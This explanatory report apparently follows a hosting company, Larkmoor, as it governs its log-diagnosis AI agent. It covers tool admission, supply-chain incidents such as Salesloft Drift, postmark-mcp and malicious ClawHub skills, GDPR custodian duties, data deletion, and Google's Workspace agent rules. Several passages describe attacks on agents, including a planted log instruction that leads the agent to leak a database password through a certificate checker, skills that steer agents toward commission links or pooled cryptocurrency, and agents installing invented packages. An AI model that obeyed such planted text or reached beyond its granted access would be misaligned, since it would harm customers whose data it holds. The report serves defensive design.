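Larkmoor can use a hash to fix the version of a program on its own machines. But if an MCP server runs on its publisher's machines, the publisher can change the program at any time, and Larkmoor has no file to check. Larkmoor can still hash the list of tools, their descriptions and the arguments they accept, and disconnect if the hash changes. This would detect a rewritten description, but not a server that began keeping copies of everything it received.

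Larkmoor prefers tools it can run itself. If a tool is only available remotely, the agent can send it only data that Larkmoor could accept the publisher keeping. The translation service did not meet this condition because it needed the text of customers' logs.

#### Harmless tools that are harmful together

An attacker could use the certificate checker to steal data, although it seemed harmless because it only reads public information. The agent that runs it can also read customers' logs. Suppose the attacker plants an instruction in the florist's log telling the agent to check a web address that begins with the florist's database password. If the agent complies, the checker contacts that address, and the attacker's server receives the password as part of the name.

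Reviewing tools one at a time won't reveal this. Reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical, because adding one tool to *n* existing tools creates *n* new pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 new groups of three. Larkmoor's agent had 12 tools, so the checker added:

12 + (12 × 11) ÷ 2 = 78 combinations

A quicker method is to label each tool by whether it can read private data, read text from outsiders, or send information out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, elastic least privilege forbids combining all three, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Larkmoor's log reader already provides the first two, because a customer's log contains private data and can contain text from outsiders. The only remaining question about any new tool is whether it can send information out.

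Larkmoor changed the checker to accept only web addresses already registered to the customer. Test builds could still connect to any address on the internet, so Larkmoor limited them to its own store of software packages.

#### Agents that extend themselves

An agent can also add capabilities without anyone requesting them. If a test build fails because a package is missing, a coding agent may install the package. It may get the name wrong or invent a plausible one that an attacker has already registered. The Australian Signals Directorate lists tools and agents that load new packages at runtime as a risk, because they increase exposure to untrusted code.

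Larkmoor's package store holds only packages that the company has approved. If the agent needs a different one, the build fails and the agent can file a request. This is annoying for customers with unusual code, who have to wait for an operator.

Agents can also write their own tools. When Larkmoor's agent writes a short script to search a long log, the script runs in a sandbox with the current task's permissions and is deleted afterwards, so it gives the agent no new authority. If the script were saved for other instances, a mistake or a planted instruction in it would affect other customers' diagnoses. A saved script therefore goes through the same procedure as an outside tool, with the agent as its author and a person as its owner.

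### Open marketplaces, curated registries and closed lists

Few companies have time to examine every tool themselves, so they often rely on somebody else's selection.

| | Open marketplace | Curated registry | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits a tool | Almost anyone can publish, sometimes after an automatic scan | The registry's operator checks each tool | The company that will use the tool checks it |
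| Speed | Minutes | Often days or weeks | As fast as the company's own reviewers |
| Coverage | Thousands of tools, including obscure ones | Mostly well-known services | Only what the company's staff have requested |
| Main risk | Malicious tools that pass the scan | Tools that change after the check | Staff who get round the list because it is slow |

A curated registry can save a company the work of checking publishers and screening for known malware. But the registry's operator can't tell whether a tool is safe with that company's data or alongside its other tools, and so would have had no reason to reject the certificate checker.

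According to the Frontier Model Forum, some AI developers route outside integrations through a directory of vetted tools but let users and companies add their own. The Forum suggests testing anything outside the directory in a sandbox before giving it real data. That is a sensible compromise for a company whose staff work on their own data, but it is riskier for a hosting company if each operator can add tools from outside the directory.

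Larkmoor uses a closed list for anything that can reach customers' systems or data, and a curated registry for everything else. It promises to answer operators' tool requests within three working days. Before it made that promise, operators could get a tool quickly only by installing it without asking.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' Salesforce accounts, where those companies keep records about their own customers. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

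Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's AWS systems and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

Between 8 and 18 August, thieves exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

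One victim was itself an infrastructure provider. Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for other organisations, published a detailed timeline:

- 12 August: the intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential.
- 17 August: the intruder exported the text of customers' support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it.
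- 23 August: Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft.
- 2 September: Cloudflare notified the affected customers.

Some customers had pasted credentials into their support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced after finding no suspicious use of them. These customers had trusted Cloudflare, and many had probably never heard of Drift.

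Most of Larkmoor's admission steps wouldn't have caught this. Salesloft was a real company, and the intruder used Drift's genuine connection. Customers couldn't read the code of a service that Salesloft ran, or pin its version with a hash. A test in isolation would have shown a chat agent working normally.

Listing the permissions could have helped. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. That might require permission to create a support case, but probably not to read all the existing ones. Cloudflare doesn't say what permissions Drift needed, but it now advises companies to give integrations the minimum access and never to use administrator accounts for vendors.

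It also recommends restricting the network addresses from which an integration can connect. The intruder used addresses at two hosting companies, AWS and DigitalOcean. Drift also ran on AWS, so the rule would have to list Drift's own addresses. A rule that accepted any AWS address would have let some of the intruder's logins through.

After the theft, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, then readmitted them one by one with new secrets and stricter controls. It now changes the secrets every week. About four and a half days passed between the intruder's first login and the export, so a weekly change would have fallen in between about 65% of the time:

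4.54 ÷ 7 ≈ 65%

Even then, changing the secret would have helped only if the intruder couldn't also take the new one from Drift. Changing secrets often is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace narrow permissions, especially when an export takes less than four minutes.

### The postmark-mcp package, September 2025

Postmark, which sends email for other companies' applications, published the code of an MCP server on GitHub so that AI agents could send email through its service. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

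The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions of the email package worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The tool still sent the email and reported success, so the agent couldn't detect the change. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

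The developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). Those dates don't fit Koi's description of a tool that had earned people's trust over months. A developer can publish fifteen versions in two days, so the number of versions isn't evidence of a long history.

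The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It reached the figure of 300 by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. Paubox reported only 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed. One organisation can download a package many times, so the number of victims could be much lower. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages, which gives it a reason to choose a high estimate.

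Several admission steps would have caught the package:

- Identifying the publisher would have ruled out every version. Postmark said it had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so its documentation couldn't have led anyone to this package.
- Reviewing each change would have shown the new line, which contained an email address that had nothing to do with the tool.
- Testing version 1.0.16 in isolation would have revealed the extra recipient, if the tester looked at the full email and not just the tool's answer.

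A company that always installed the latest version would have received the malicious version, 1.0.16, automatically. Pinning the version by hash would have protected a company that had already approved 1.0.15, but a company that first installed 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. Listing the permissions wouldn't have helped much, because an email tool has to read and send email. A signature wouldn't have helped either, because the developer who wrote the malicious line also controlled the releases.

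The public database entry dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. Larkmoor had planned to wait seven days before accepting updates, but chose 14 because of this case.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but that didn't remove it from computers where people had installed it. Each company had to find its own copies, which is much easier if the tool has an owner who knows where it runs.

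### Malicious skills for OpenClaw, 2026

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can use skills from an open marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classed 341 (12%) as malicious. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824 (about 8%).

Even the lower rate adds up. If someone installs five skills at random, the chance that at least one is malicious is:

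1 − (1 − 0.077)⁵ ≈ 33%

People don't choose skills at random, so a careful user would face a lower risk and someone looking for a cryptocurrency tool a higher one. Other counts also differ. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a finding by Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first weeks were malicious. All three companies sell security products, and Palo Alto now offers Koi's, so these estimates aren't fully independent. But OpenClaw accepts the basic finding, and wrote in a later post that agent skills' reputation for being insecure "is earned".

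Of the first 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign and used nearly the same trick. A skill's instructions listed a "prerequisite" that told the user to download a program or paste a command from another website. The program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Three of the other six skills got users to install a fake program called AuthTool in much the same way. A reviewer could have rejected all 338, about 99% of the malicious skills, with a single rule against skills that require an unreviewed program from elsewhere.

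The last three needed different checks. Two contained a working market search with a hidden command around line 180, which gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. To find the command, a reviewer would have had to read all the code, or run a search in isolation and record the connections it made. The third was described as a weather tool, but it read the agent's configuration file and sent the contents to an outside site. Listing its permissions would have exposed it, because a weather tool does not need that file.

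Pinning versions would not have stopped skills that were malicious from the start. Checking the publisher's identity would have caught the 29 that imitated the name of ClawHub's own tool, but many of the others weren't presented as coming from any particular publisher.

OpenClaw responded by announcing that it would automatically scan every published skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. It also began rescanning active skills daily, according to IT Digest, which quotes the company's warning that scanning "won't catch everything".

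Unit 42 then studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Two used the old prerequisite trick with a new server. In a third, the attacker added 22 megabytes of padding to a text file because many scanners skip very large files.

The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered financial advice. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without changing the skill, so its hash would still have matched. The other skill got users' agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to profit from launching a new token.

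A malware scanner looks for harmful programs, but these skills worked by telling the agent what to do. A person who read either skill's instructions would probably have objected. An isolation test would also have revealed the product list, because it would have shown a connection to an outside site before every answer.

ClawHub has since added checks for this problem. *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that every skill now has a card describing what it does, who published it and where it came from. ClawHub verifies the card instead of relying on the publisher's description. A second scanner looks for hidden instructions. ClawHub added both after the period that Unit 42 studied, so Unit 42's findings can't show whether they work.

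## Holding customers' data as a custodian

In April, Larkmoor's sales manager wanted a list of online shops whose orders were growing, so she could offer them bigger servers. The support operators could have compiled most of it from logs they read every day. No access control would have stopped them, because they had permission to read each log. But the florist lets Larkmoor read its logs to repair its website, and never agreed to their use for sales.

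Access control decides who may read data. A custodian also needs rules for what happens afterwards:

- Purpose: what the reader may use the data for.
- Retention: how long the custodian keeps each copy.
- Onward sharing: which other companies may receive the data.
- Return: what the owner gets back on leaving, and what the custodian then destroys.

### What Article 28 of the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, makes many of these rules compulsory for personal data. An organisation that decides why and how to use the data is a controller, and one that handles it on the controller's behalf is a processor. If the florist is in the EU, it is the controller of its buyers' names and addresses, and Larkmoor is a processor because storing data counts as handling it, even if nobody at Larkmoor looks at it.

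Article 28 requires a contract between the two. Under that contract, the processor must:

- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else
- bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality, and keep the data secure
- get the controller's written authorization before it passes data to another processor (a subprocessor), and hold the subprocessor to the same duties
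- help the controller answer people who ask to see, correct or erase their data, and help it deal with breaches
- delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires the processor to keep it
- give the controller the information it needs to check all this, and allow audits.

If a subprocessor fails in its duties, the original processor is liable to the controller. A processor that chooses its own purposes for the data counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Larkmoor would have been in that position if it had compiled the sales list from personal data.

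The article doesn't protect the florist's wholesale prices, because they aren't personal data. For those, the florist depends mainly on its contract.

### What the contract promises

A small customer usually has to accept the provider's standard contract. Such contracts cover the duties in Article 28, but in ways that suit the provider:

| Duty | Common contract term | What it means for the florist |
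|---|---|---|
| Follow the customer's instructions | The contract itself counts as the instructions | The florist gives its instructions by accepting text that the provider wrote |
| Get authorization for subprocessors | The customer authorizes them in general and receives notice of new ones | It can object, but its only remedy may be to leave |
| Allow audits | The provider supplies an outside auditor's report | It learns about the controls in general but little about its own data |
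| Delete data at the end | The provider deletes within a maximum period | Copies can survive for months |

Google's standard data processing terms for cloud customers, for example, have allowed up to 180 days for deletion.

The rule about instructions is the easiest to weaken. In an archived version of Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, a Starter Edition customer would "instruct Google to use Your Content" to develop Google's machine learning technologies. Customers could opt out of having future content used for training, and the clause excluded data from a connected Workspace account. Google was formally following instructions, but it wrote them and benefited from them, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether the purpose was really the customer's.

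A provider can also promise more in a contract than Article 28 requires. In its Workspace agreement, Google promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a core service without a similar replacement, which gives customers time to move their data. Google makes exceptions for legal requirements, security risks and any "substantial economic or material technical burden". The last exception is broad enough to make the promise much weaker.

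### Limiting the provider's own access

Technical controls can make some breaches of the contract harder or impossible. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, Larkmoor's options are:

| Control | What it adds | What Larkmoor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Staff know the rules, and Larkmoor can discipline them | Read and copy anything that staff permissions allow |
| Customer approval of staff access | The florist must agree before an operator opens its data | Misuse data after approval, or skip approval in an emergency |
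| Access logs shown to the customer | The florist sees each access, including emergency access | Read the data first and explain later |
| Encryption with keys the customer holds | Stored data is unreadable without the florist's key | Read data while a program on Larkmoor's servers is using it |
| Hardware that excludes operators | Data stays encrypted in a running program's memory too | Delete or withhold the data, watch traffic patterns, or attack the hardware |

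Policy is still necessary because it is the only control in the table that covers what the data is used for. Larkmoor's policy now forbids using customers' logs for sales, and the sales manager gets her list from invoices instead.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval are commercial versions of customer approval. Both make exceptions, and Microsoft's Azure documentation lists emergencies and outside legal demands among them. Customer approval can delay a night-time repair until the florist wakes up. Larkmoor therefore lets each customer choose in advance between approving every access and receiving a notice afterwards.

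Logs of staff access help most when the customer compares them with its own records. If an operator opened the florist's database on a Sunday when the florist had no open support request, they have good reason to ask why. But Larkmoor writes the log, so the florist has to trust that nothing is missing from it.

#### Who holds the key

"Customer-managed keys" can mean several things. In the most common arrangement, the key is stored in the provider's key service. The customer can disable it, but while it is active, the provider's systems can use it to decrypt the data. In a stricter arrangement, the customer keeps the key outside the provider's systems, which have to request its use. The customer can refuse a request, but after one succeeds, the provider's machines still hold readable data.

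With client-side encryption, the customer encrypts the data before sending it, and the provider never has the key. Google offers this for Workspace, its email and document service. Help Net Security's *Google's Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026) notes that the encryption limits Google's access too. Without the key, the provider can't search the contents or let an AI agent read them, and a customer that loses the key loses the data.

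The florist can encrypt its exported backups this way, but it can't easily encrypt the live database, because the database program on Larkmoor's servers needs readable data to find an order.

#### Hardware that keeps operators out

Some processors can protect data in use by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An operator with full control of the server then sees only encrypted memory. The customer also needs to know that its data is going to such a machine and not an imitation, which it can check through a process called remote attestation:

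1. Larkmoor starts the florist's database in a protected virtual machine.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software that started, and signs it.
3. The florist's key service checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. If both are correct, the key service sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected machine.

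Apple uses a related design for AI requests that are too large for its phones. In its Private Cloud Compute system, staff cannot log in to the servers that handle the requests, and Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

The florist still has to trust the chip maker and its own database software. The hardware also protects less against the company that owns the building. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached between a server's processor and its memory, to extract secrets from protected machines on current Intel and AMD chips. Neither company promises protection against such physical attacks. The hardware would stop a dishonest Larkmoor operator who had only remote access, but it might not stop a skilled one with physical access to the server.

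If the florist shut Larkmoor out, the diagnosis agent couldn't read the florist's logs either. Most of Larkmoor's customers prefer quick repairs, so they have to rely mainly on the policy and the logs to protect their data.

### When an agent reads the data

A human operator who reads the florist's log remembers a few lines of it. When the agent reads the same log, it sends the text to a language model that Larkmoor rents from an outside AI developer. The developer keeps prompts and answers for 30 days to check for abuse. Larkmoor also keeps an encrypted copy of the text in its audit store, and part of the log appears in a support ticket, quoted in the diagnosis.

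The model's developer is therefore a subprocessor. Larkmoor has to name it to customers, get their authorization and hold it to the duties in Larkmoor's own contract with them. The translation service was a subprocessor too, at least for logs that contained personal data, but Larkmoor hadn't told any customer about it. By pasting in the service's API key, the support operator probably put Larkmoor in breach of Article 28 for every EU customer whose personal data was in those logs.

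#### Memory and mixing between customers

In spring, Larkmoor gave the agent a memory so that it could use what it learned from one failure to diagnose the next. The agent wrote a short note after each diagnosis and searched all the notes for similar errors before starting another. The diagnoses got faster. But the agent could search notes about every customer, even though each token covers only one. An instance working for a bakery could therefore read information about the florist that its token would never have let it fetch from the API.

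Mistakes of this kind also happen in ordinary software. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, took its new MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have exposed some customers' data to users at other companies.

Larkmoor gave each customer a separate memory, and its software opens only the one named in the agent's token. Telling the agent to ignore other customers' notes would have left the separation to the model's judgement. A general lesson can move to a shared memory once a person has removed anything that identifies a customer. The agent learns more slowly this way, because most notes never reach the shared memory.

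#### Training

A provider that trains a model on customers' data uses the data for a new purpose and creates a copy that it can't easily delete. A language model can memorise parts of its training text and later repeat them to somebody else. The only reliable way to remove one customer's data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data. An opt-out that applies only to future data leaves the earlier data in the model.

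Storing data for an agent to look up is easier to reverse than training a model on it. The AI assistant company Unless says in its notice *For customers* that it may keep the contents of a customer's Google Drive in a database for its assistant to search, but doesn't use them to train models. If the customer leaves, Unless can delete the database entries. Larkmoor's contract with its model's developer also bans training on anything the agent sends.

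### One deletion request

On 1 June the florist closes its account and asks Larkmoor to delete everything. Larkmoor first sends it a copy of the website and database. It then has to deal with all of these:

| Copy | What Larkmoor does | Gone by |
|---|---|---|
| Live website and database | Hides them at once and destroys them after seven days | 8 June |
| Finished builds of the website's code | Deletes them after the same delay | 8 June |
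| Log extracts in support tickets | Deletes the text and keeps the ticket numbers | 8 June |
| Text the agent read, in the audit store | Destroys the florist's encryption key | 8 June |
| Text sent to the model's developer | Relies on the 30-day limit; the last diagnosis was on 28 May | 27 June |
| Nightly backups | Lets each copy expire after 35 days | 12 July |
| The agent's notes | Deletes the florist's memory and searches the shared one | 8 June, except for one note |
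| Part of a log at the translation service | Asks the service to delete it | Unknown |
| Audit records without the text | Keeps them for 12 months | The following July |
| Invoices | Keeps them as long as tax law requires | Some years later |

Three of these caused trouble. Larkmoor had expected the last backup to expire on 6 July, 35 days after the request. But the backup program went on copying the hidden database every night until 7 June, so the last copy survived until 12 July:

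6 + 35 = 41 days

The soft delete protected the florist in case it had closed the account by mistake, but it also delayed the deletion. Larkmoor could have stopped the backups on 1 June, but then an accident during the waiting week would have left no recent copy. It kept the arrangement and changed its contract to promise deletion within 45 days.

The stray note was in the shared memory. It explained a fault in a payment plug-in and named the buyer whose order had triggered it. The person who approved the note had removed the florist's name but missed the buyer's. A search for the florist's customer number didn't find the note, but a search for the names in the florist's order table did. Larkmoor ran that search before destroying the table because the table was its only list of the names.

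The translation service replied that it had deleted the log extract. Larkmoor can't verify this and had no contract requiring the deletion. In its letter to the florist, Larkmoor explains this and gives the deletion date for every other copy, because "we have deleted all your data" would have been false.

Larkmoor keeps the audit records and invoices for its own purposes, so it is the controller for any personal data in them and has to justify keeping them.

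A request to erase one person's data can be harder. If one of the florist's buyers asks for erasure while the florist's account is still open, the florist can delete her orders from the live database in a minute. But the orders stay in the backups for up to 35 days, and they come back if Larkmoor restores a backup. Larkmoor therefore lets customers list the numbers of deleted orders, and deletes those orders again after any restoration.

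### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can order a company to keep data that it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The publishers believed the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and argued that users who had got round a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

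OpenAI normally destroys a deleted chat within 30 days. Someone who deleted a chat about their health on 20 April could have expected it to be gone by 20 May, but on 13 May a court ordered OpenAI to preserve such data. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already preserved.

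The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, and most use of OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI, it didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI had no stored output to preserve for those API customers. A company that never stores data can protect customers from such an order much better than one that promises to delete the data later.

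Preserved data can also reach other people. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The sample came from OpenAI's ordinary records rather than from deleted chats, but the users whose conversations were in it had not expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

The GDPR makes it harder to obey American court orders to keep data. Article 28 lets a processor keep personal data after the service ends only if EU or member state law requires it, so an American court order is not enough. A processor with European customers and American servers may therefore have to violate either the order or the GDPR.

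Larkmoor checked what would have happened if a court order about the florist had arrived on 5 June. Its deletion program couldn't pause deletions for just one customer, so an operator would have had to stop them for all 5,000. Larkmoor added a hold for individual customers, which moves their data to a separate store that only two named people can open. In its contract, Larkmoor now warns customers that a court can delay deletion and promises to tell them if this happens, unless the law forbids it.

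### Google's rules for agents that reach Workspace data

Google holds email and documents for organisations that use Workspace, many of which want to connect AI agents made by other companies. On 24 November 2026, Google announced rules for those agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* reported Google's argument that its existing interfaces were built "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". The PocketOS deletion showed that an agent can hold a valid token and still do something its user never intended.

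Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* describes the main rules, some of which are in a contract called the Workspace AI Tools Addendum:

- Connection: from 1 February 2027, agents must connect through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool. Conventional applications can go on using the ordinary API.
- Identity: each outside agent needs an OAuth client ID of its own, so that administrators can tell agents from other applications.
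- Confirmation: a user must confirm sensitive actions, such as sending email, changing who can see a file, or editing in bulk.
- Storage: the agent's maker may not store raw Workspace data permanently, and may keep certain information derived from it for only 30 days.
- Training: the maker may not train models on the data.
- Disconnection: when a customer disconnects the agent or revokes its access, the maker must delete the data and everything derived from it.

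#### How far Google can enforce them

Despite the rule on connection, an agent that keeps calling the ordinary API directly will still get answers, but only within the limits of the free tier, according to Gerke's article *Google zieht die Zügel an* on the German site Hardwareluxx. The rule also depends on Google recognising such an agent. Google's MCP servers reject clients that aren't registered as agents, but an agent might be hard to distinguish from a conventional application if it is registered as one.

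Separate client IDs don't narrow what an agent can access. According to Google's set-up guide, agents inherit the user's permissions and data controls. An agent may therefore be able to open every file its user can, unless its OAuth scopes or the administrator's rules prevent it. Google plans to add approvals that expire and a way to block agents from particular emails, files and folders, which would help limit this access.

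Accounts of the confirmation rule differ. Help Net Security says the MCP servers and the command-line tool enforce confirmation, while the Japanese report *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (Mynavi News, 2026) says confirmation follows policies that each company's administrators set. The Japanese report also specifies email sent outside the company, a narrower rule that would produce fewer prompts. Fewer prompts matter because most of Anthropic's testers approved even a dangerous command. Google logs both the agent's actions and the user's approvals.

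All of this happens on Google's servers, where software can block a request. Storage and training happen on the agent maker's servers, where Google can enforce its rules only through a contract and the threat of cutting off access. Google can ask for evidence, and it had already warned developers in May that it might require an audit. But an auditor can miss a copy, just as Larkmoor missed the note in its agent's memory.

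Google's policy for developers already imposed some of these duties. It banned selling Workspace users' data, using it for advertising, or training any model on it other than the user's own personalised one. It also barred the developer's staff from reading the data, except with the user's consent or for a few purposes such as security. The larger changes are the compulsory route and the limit on storage.

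#### What the storage limit does to an assistant

The 30-day limit covers vector embeddings, memory indexes, user profiles and maps of an organisation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, which an assistant uses to find relevant documents without rereading them all. Embeddings can reveal a good deal about the original text, so it is reasonable to limit how long they are kept.

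It also has a cost that depends on Google's quotas. The free tier allows 5,000 MCP requests a day for each product and each project, a project being the account through which a developer uses Google's services. Suppose an assistant has to reread each file every 30 days to rebuild its index, and one file takes one request:

5,000 × 30 = 150,000 files

If a customer has 400,000 files, rereading them takes 80 days, so the oldest parts of the index expire long before the assistant can replace them. The limit may be tighter in practice. Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* reports that some MCP operations count as several requests, and a developer who serves many customers from one project has to split the 150,000 requests among them. An assistant that searches Drive only when a user asks a question would need far fewer requests and no index, but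 it might give worse answers.

A developer who needs more can move to a paid tier. From 1 April 2027, Google will charge those developers for MCP requests to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, starting with the first request. In August 2026, Google's *Usage limits* for the ordinary Calendar API allowed 1,000,000 requests a day before charges. That figure isn't directly comparable with the free tier's cap, because it is a billing threshold and because an MCP operation can do more than a single API call.

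#### Protection for customers or control over rivals

Google's case is strongest on security. When Google (2026) opened a preview of the MCP servers in May, it listed API abuse and "unintended large-scale data egress" (data leaving in bulk) as risks of agents working at scale. The theft through Drift was an example of such egress, and a low quota would have slowed it. Google also applies some of the same controls to agents that customers build with its own tools. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) lists agent identities, auditing and human approval among them. Google says more than 99% of active developers stay within the free quotas.

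But Google also sells Gemini, which competes with many of the agents that the rules cover. A rival has to get the data the way Google prescribes, delete its index after 30 days and perhaps pay for each request needed to rebuild it. Google already holds the original documents, so it has much less need for another lasting copy. The 99% figure is also weaker than it looks, because it counts developers rather than their users, and the few developers who exceed the quotas probably include the largest competitors. Playtech, citing Business Insider, notes that automated access could become a separate source of revenue. Microsoft also limits requests to its equivalent service but hasn't announced a similar charge.

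Developers might be wary because of earlier disputes. In February 2026 Google restricted the accounts of people who had used its AI models through an outside agent, OpenClaw. Some of them reported also losing access to Gmail and Workspace, according to The Indian Express' *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in ‘malicious usage’* (2026). Google blamed a surge in malicious use and promised a way to regain access for people who hadn't known the rules. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the action "pretty draconian". If the users' reports are right, a dispute about an AI product cut some customers off from their own email, which a custodian should avoid whatever the merits of the dispute.

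Google has also made outside agents easier to connect. In March it published a command-line tool with instructions for OpenClaw, but didn't officially support it, according to TechRadar's *Google has quietly made Workspace apps work better with OpenClaw*. The November rules made this way of connecting agents a supported option.

Netskope, a security company that scans customers' Workspace data, used to serve all its customers through one shared Google project and service account. After Google announced an earlier plan to charge for heavy use of the ordinary API from December 2026, Netskope began moving each customer to its own project and account. Its reasons were quotas and cost, but the move also improves security, since a thief who steals one of the new accounts should reach only one customer's data.

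The separate identities, confirmations and deletion on disconnection protect customers regardless of who made the agent. The charges are harder to justify as protection, because a thief with enough money can pay them. The case for the 30-day limit is mixed. It reduces what a thief could take from an agent's maker, but customers own the documents, and some would gladly let an assistant keep its index for a year. They can't choose to do so because Google sets the same limit for everyone.

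Larkmoor had to make similar decisions when customers began asking to connect their own agents to its API. It requires a separate identity for each agent and confirmation before any irreversible action. It also limits data storage to 30 days, which the customer can extend in writing. Larkmoor's own diagnosis agent follows the same rules, so its memory now deletes each note about a customer after 30 days unless that customer has agreed to a longer period.

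## Judging whether a deployment meets current guidance

The recruitment firm that hosts its software at Larkmoor asked whether the diagnosis agent met current guidance. Larkmoor compared the agent with four sources, none of them legally binding:

- The Five Eyes guidance is advice. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026 with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (the five countries' intelligence alliance is called Five Eyes).
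- AWS offers both advice and products. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarizes what the company told NIST. In December 2026 AWS also announced IAM for Agents, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*.
- The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list least privilege as the first of ten principles, but say it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".
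- NIST's agent identity project has no requirements yet. In November 2026 NIST was still seeking comments and deciding what the project should produce, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses there instead of AI.)

| Question | Five Eyes guidance | AWS | Singapore Consensus | NIST's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
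| Who may act | A separate identity for each agent, and a new check for each request | Fixed controls outside the model, and an identity for each agent | Only the permissions the current task needs | Asking how existing identity standards apply |
| Recording | Logs of tool use, which agents can't write to | Detailed traces that agents can't edit | Records that link an action to an agent and to whoever authorized it | Asking how to audit agents |
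| Adding capabilities | An approved list of tools and versions | One gateway between agents and their tools | Only the tools the task needs | No answer yet |
| Customers' data | Non-sensitive tasks only, and controls against leaks | Isolated models and encrypted logs | Limits on an agent's access to files and networks | No answer yet |

The last row has the largest gaps. The advice is mostly about keeping data from leaking, with little on what a custodian may use the data for, how long to keep it or when to return it. Larkmoor has to rely on its contracts and the GDPR for those rules. Google's Workspace rules also cover some of them, but only for agents that connect to Workspace.

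The row on adding capabilities doesn't settle who should approve a new tool. The table also has few numbers. It doesn't specify how quickly a revoked credential must stop working, or how many legitimate calls a company may wrongly refuse.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect that courts will probably use a published NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and that government buyers and insurers will start to require it.

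### Whether agents need new standards

NIST ran two consultations on agents in early 2026. The one on security in general drew more than 80 substantive comments, which Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed. The one on the identity project drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

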